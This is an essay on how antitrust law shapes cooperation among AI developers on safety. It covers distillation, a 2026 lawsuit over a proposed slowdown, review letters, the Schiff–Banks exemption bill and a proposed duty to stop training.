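In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had given lawyers some idea of how the agencies would view a joint project, though they were not written with AI in mind. Without them, a researcher who finds a fault that probably affects a rival's model may have to wait for legal review before telling the rival.

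The clearest example is *distillation*, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model to copy much of its ability cheaply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each described large-scale distillation of their models by Chinese companies. This harms all three, and they would reveal little by sharing information about suspicious accounts, so rivalry is a weak reason not to. But Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members were cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, "have not had a conversation about how to counter it."

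That seems to conflict with Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), which cites an April Bloomberg report that the same three companies were working together against Chinese copying. Both accounts could be true if the companies share signs of distillation but do not plan a joint response.

These sources are not neutral. The Just Security article recommends a bill that its writers helped to develop, and Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from it. It is also easier for a company to blame the law than to admit that it would rather keep its findings to itself. The article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

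### The evidence that they are not

Cooperation grew after the guidelines were withdrawn. Three months later, the Forum's members signed their agreement to exchange threat information, and that summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Cooperation might have grown faster with the guidelines in place, but their withdrawal did not stop it.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI's Lehane also saw no need for a waiver and pointed to airlines, which have long helped one another with safety. But OpenAI was already in talks with its rivals, so saying that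 those talks needed an exemption would have suggested that they were unlawful.

Anthropic had also shown that it could organise a large joint project under existing law. In Project Glasswing, it gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to a powerful unreleased model, Claude Mythos, to find and repair security flaws in important software. Google took part, though it competes with Anthropic. Singh, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, thinks the consortium might break the law because a smaller security firm outside it could not protect its products as early as a member could. Anthropic's lawyers evidently judged the risk acceptable.

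Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Antitrust law can't easily explain who cooperates with whom, since SpaceXAI faces the same statutes as Google and OpenAI but does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Legal costs better explain the absence of start-ups, which have fewer lawyers.

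The lack of a joint limit on training fits both accounts, because such an agreement would carry the most legal risk and also demand the most from rivals. A joint response to distillation would be a better test. If the Justice Department approved one and the Forum's members started it within weeks, that would indicate that legal concerns had been the obstacle. If they still did nothing, the obstacle was probably something else.

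### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They say the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the essay on the day it appeared, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable.

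Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accuse the developers of taking a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, but do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They trace the coordination to the July staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. No court seems to have ruled in the case by early December.

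The plaintiffs will have to show more than similar opinions. Praising an essay falls short of promising to follow it, and the July statement asked the government to act, which the law generally protects. But the essay proposed an agreement among named competitors, and three of them answered within hours. A judge could find that worth investigating, and the companies would then have to hand over internal messages even if they eventually won.

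The suit did not end joint safety work. On September 29, eleven days after the filing, leaders of all four defendants and the heads of Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. President Trump called the accord "morally binding." It does not limit the pace of development, which was the part of Amodei's plan that provoked the suit.

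A developer's timeline affects how much it should fear such a case. Suppose a judgment takes five years and interest is 10%. Allowing also for the chance that the race ends before the judgment, a developer with a two-year horizon should discount the $360 million in the earlier example to about $18 million. That is less than the $150 million it would gain by joining the delay, so it would join. A developer with a 20-year horizon would discount the $360 million only to about $170 million, which still outweighs the gain.

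By this reasoning, legal fear is a bigger obstacle to cooperation when timelines are longer. The reasoning leaves out a lot, because a court order can stop an agreement within weeks and a company that loses the race will still be around to pay. But if executives who expect superintelligence in two years let the prospect of a judgment in 2031 decide what they do, they either don't fully believe their own forecasts or have left the decision to lawyers who don't share them.

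### Letters and guidelines

A company can describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the project. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. According to Just Security, both often take months, which is too long for a researcher with an urgent finding.

The two antitrust agencies can respond much faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 and public health within seven days of receiving the information they needed. Singh points out that the Justice Department then cleared several joint efforts by medical suppliers to make and distribute protective equipment and medicines.

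The same speed would help AI developers that want to exchange incident reports or respond jointly to distillation. The precedent is weaker for a pause, because the medical suppliers cooperated to get more goods to customers, whereas developers would be asking to supply less.

A review letter also binds very few people. It makes a federal case less likely but doesn't rule one out, and a subscriber or a state attorney general can still sue. The letter may not outlast the officials who sent it. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Gail Slater, left after less than a year, and Omeed Assefi was acting head by April 2026. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Stanley Woodward, a more senior official, took direct control in late June without a formal announcement.

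New guidelines would cover whole categories of cooperation, so developers would not need to ask the agencies about each project. The agencies opened a public inquiry in February 2026 into what should replace the old guidelines, and several research organisations asked them to address AI security. Antitrust experts were still asking for such guidance in November. But guidelines, like letters, would bind only the agencies that issued them.

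### The 2015 precedent

Companies also once cited antitrust risk as their reason for not telling one another about computer attacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent the legitimate exchange of such information. That did not reassure everyone, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts the exchange of threat information and related help from antitrust law. Just Security says the Act may not have legalized much new conduct but made the law far clearer.

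Just Security also concludes that the Act doesn't cover the newer risks from AI, a stricter reading than Felstead's. Congress also wrote the Act to expire after ten years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for a few months, so a developer would have to check that the exemption was in force before relying on it.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, together with two members of the House. These are its main provisions:

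| Provision | What it does |
|---|---|
| Section 2 | Defines six covered risks: theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with making dangerous weapons; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; loss of human control; AI that improves itself in a way that creates any of these dangers; and break-ins that create them or serve one of the four countries |
| Section 3(a)(1) | Lets companies exchange information, staff, data and equipment in good faith to reduce a covered risk |
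| Section 3(a)(2) | Lets them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI for the same purpose, if they first notify the Justice Department in writing |
| Section 3(b) | Protects a company that receives help only if it uses the help for security and has controls against other uses |
| Section 3(c) | Makes the company prove that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk |
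| Section 3(d) | Says that the information clause does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost data, and preserves private suits over anything not exempt |
| Section 3(e) | Keeps the notices of planned delays secret |
| Section 4 | Lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop an unlawful action if the company cannot prove its defence, or if the action would probably increase the covered risks overall |

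The second clause of section 3(a) matters most for pacing. Developers would have to give notice of a joint delay but would not need permission. The bill sets no waiting period, so they could lawfully begin the delay on the day they sent the notice.

They would still take a risk, because "exclusive purpose" allows only an insubstantial part of the action to serve other ends. A leading developer gains commercially from a freeze that preserves its lead. If one of its executives mentioned that advantage in an email, a court might decide that the delay had two purposes, and the company would lose its protection. The bill also excludes a good deal of ordinary safety research. For example, a joint project to stop chatbots from giving bad medical advice would not obviously address any of the six risks.

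The list of forbidden practices in section 3(d) applies to exchanges of information but not to agreed delays. If three developers delayed their releases by the same six months, they might reduce a real danger and also avoid having to cut prices. Only the bill's exclusive-purpose test and the Attorney General's powers would prevent them from abusing the delay, and the secret notices would make abuse harder for customers to discover. Congress could fix this by extending the list to agreed delays and requiring each notice to be published after the delay ends.

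An exemption could also partly replace a long horizon, because courts could then enforce the agreement. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a contract with a penalty of more than 2 for cheating would remove the temptation even in a single round. A developer that wanted to escape the contract could still claim that the bill did not cover it, and the other developers would have to prove that it did.

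*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In mid-September Claims Journal also cited a source who said the Schiff–Banks bill was part of that package, but gave slim odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of 2026. There is no sign that it had become law by early December.

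### Remedies set against the time left

The remedies differ in what they allow, how soon they could arrive and whom they bind:

| Remedy | What it covers | Likely delay | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | One described project | A week at best, often months | The Justice Department, loosely |
| New guidelines | General types of cooperation | Unknown, with the inquiry open since February 2026 | The two federal agencies, loosely |
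| 2015 Act | Information and help concerning cyber threats | None while it is in force | Federal agencies, private plaintiffs and largely the states |
| Schiff–Banks bill | Six AI security risks, including joint delays | Perhaps 20 months, if Congress moves as it did in 2014–15 | The same as the 2015 Act |
| Duty to stop | Whatever Congress requires | Probably years | Every developer under American law |

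How much a delay matters depends on the developer's horizon. If the race has a constant chance of ending at any time, as in the earlier calculations, this is the chance that it is still going on when the remedy arrives:

| Delay | One-year horizon | Two-year horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 98% | 99% | Over 99% |
| Six months | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 20 months | 19% | 43% | 85% |
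| Three years | 5% | 22% | 74% |

A developer that expects ten more years of dealings has reason to wait for a good statute, but one that expects only two should want a review letter now, even though a letter protects it from far fewer potential plaintiffs. OpenAI has said that AI systems may be doing a considerable part of its research by March 2028, which is 20 months after Schiff and Banks introduced their bill.

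If timelines are short, developers can therefore use only the remedies that suit modest cooperation. A letter can settle whether two companies may compare incidents, but neither a letter nor guidelines can protect a binding limit on output from private suits. Developers could ask for letters now on incident reports and joint tests while Congress considers other forms of cooperation. This would at least show how much their lawyers' caution had been limiting cooperation.

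### The case against an exemption

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He thinks they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, but by October the administration was saying much the same, judging by the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption companies sought as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

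Assefi was more open in April. He said his division had to crack down on unlawful collaboration but should not be afraid to explore new approaches to a new problem.

If three leading developers agree to slow down under an antitrust exemption and nobody else has to, the companies behind them get a chance to catch up. The exemption protects the leaders from competition only if regulation also slows those rivals or keeps them out. Ferguson objects to that combination of exemption and regulation. The objection is serious because developers have a good safety reason to want both, since a pause among three companies achieves little if a fourth does not slow down.

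Hanley and Rao (2026), writing for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, are harsher. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the request for an exemption "a ruse." They don't oppose safety talks, and they propose a way to structure them until Washington provides better leadership. OpenAI's statements give them some support, since it is one of the companies that would benefit most from an exemption and says it can start coordinating without one. But OpenAI was talking about safety coordination in general, not an enforceable limit on training.

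In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers on whether agreements to slow AI need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or quick review letters. One noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards, and another doubted that Congress could write a coherent exemption. The carmakers' example and the evidence of collusion through research ventures give these worries some weight.

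Guidance, the experts' preferred remedy, would probably be enough for incident reports, joint tests and shared research, where the law is already fairly favourable. It would do much less for agreed pacing, the hardest form of cooperation. One of the experts who favoured guidance warned that the engineers' case arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against a loss of competition. If that is right, only Congress, not the agencies, could approve a pause that reduces competition for the sake of safety.

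### A duty to stop

Another expert in the Chamber's poll rejected an exemption, arguing that the developers had already shown that their own incentives do not make AI safe. The expert proposed regulating them in advance. Congress could, for instance, require a developer to stop training when a model fails a specified test. Companies would face no antitrust risk for obeying.

Such a duty would also apply to developers that refuse to cooperate, which no exemption can do. In the original prisoner's dilemma, cheating on a partner gains 2. If a regulator catches half of all breaches and developers expect a fine of more than 4 when caught, cheating is unprofitable, even for a developer that expects no further dealings with anyone. But the regulator has to impose the fine before the race is decided, and in a winner-take-all race the fine might have to be larger than any company could pay, so an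 order to shut down the training run would work better.

People who oppose an exemption but accept that the danger is real should find this attractive, because it does not rely on trusting rivals who meet in private. The main difficulty is passing it. Trump opposes robust regulation, and the White House accord says only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time." Those steps concern controls and audits, so even a law that copied all of them would not require anyone to stop.
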